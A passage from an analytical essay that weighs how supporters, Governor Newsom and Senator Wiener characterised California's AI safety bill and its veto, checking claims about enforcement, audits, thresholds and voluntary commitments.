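Marcus supported the bill even though he thought it did too little. Just after the August amendments, he wrote that they had "significantly weakened" it, and he doubted that requiring "reasonable care" would trouble companies worth billions of dollars. He also thought the bill was too narrow, since it did little about disinformation, bias or deepfakes. He still wanted it passed because he thought it might deter carelessness and would protect whistleblowers. His most important reason was that its defeat would make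 Big Tech look unbeatable and set back future state and federal efforts. He also hoped it would push companies such as OpenAI to keep their safety promises, which he accused them of falling short on.

Marcus, a disappointed supporter of the bill, did not oversell it, but he understated the state's power to enforce it. He wrote that the state could basically use it only "after something really bad happens". As thezvi correctly explained, the final text let the Attorney General seek a court order over a violation before anyone was hurt.

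In a mid-August article in *Fortune*, Bengio (2024) called the bill both a "light touch and measured first step" and "a bare minimum for effective regulation". These descriptions are compatible because "light touch" refers to the burden on companies, while "bare minimum" compares the bill with the danger. Even the smallest requirement that the danger justifies can be entirely new to the companies that have to meet it.

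In their letter of 7 August, Bengio and his fellow professors made the comparison explicitly, calling the bill "remarkably light-touch" relative to the risks. They were careful to claim only that the voluntary commitments covered "many" of the bill's measures, and they praised the whistleblower protections in particular. They were less careful when they cited the bill's reliance on "company self-assessments of risk" as evidence that it was light. Developers did have to assess their own models, but the version of the bill then in print also required outside audits from 2028, which the professors did not mention. This omission gave readers the same misleading impression as the campaign's website.

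### What Newsom's veto message answered

Newsom's veto message did not include any of the supporters' overstated claims or mention the voluntary commitments, negligence law or the cost of compliance. He did not turn the "codifies" claim against Wiener in the obvious way, by arguing that the bill was unnecessary because labs had already promised to be careful. He wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", so he agreed with supporters that promises were not enough.

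He objected that the bill's "stringent standards" would apply whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk setting, which was not a direct answer to "light touch" either. He was right that use did not determine who had to comply, since coverage depended on the size and cost of the model. But his objection is less fair as a description of the requirements, because the safeguards had to address critical harm and a model with no dangerous abilities would have needed few of them.

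Newsom's other main complaint was that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. In his office's response, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called any such suggestion "patently absurd", arguing that leading AI experts had helped write the bill. Their involvement is a reason to take the bill seriously, but it does not establish that 10^26 operations was the right threshold. A year later, however, Newsom signed SB 53, which used the same threshold and applied its fullest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. His objection to sorting models by size evidently did not rule out a law that did so.

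The veto message therefore gives no evidence that overstated claims helped or harmed the bill. It is the governor's public justification and may leave out arguments that influenced the decision in private.

Wiener also overstated his case in his reply to the veto. After repeating that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public", he added that AI companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Yet in July he had stressed to two investment firms that developers were already liable under existing law. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Wang and colleagues class as mandatory, was also still in force and required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the federal government. Wiener would have been right to say that no American statute required a lab to test a model for catastrophic risk before releasing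 it.
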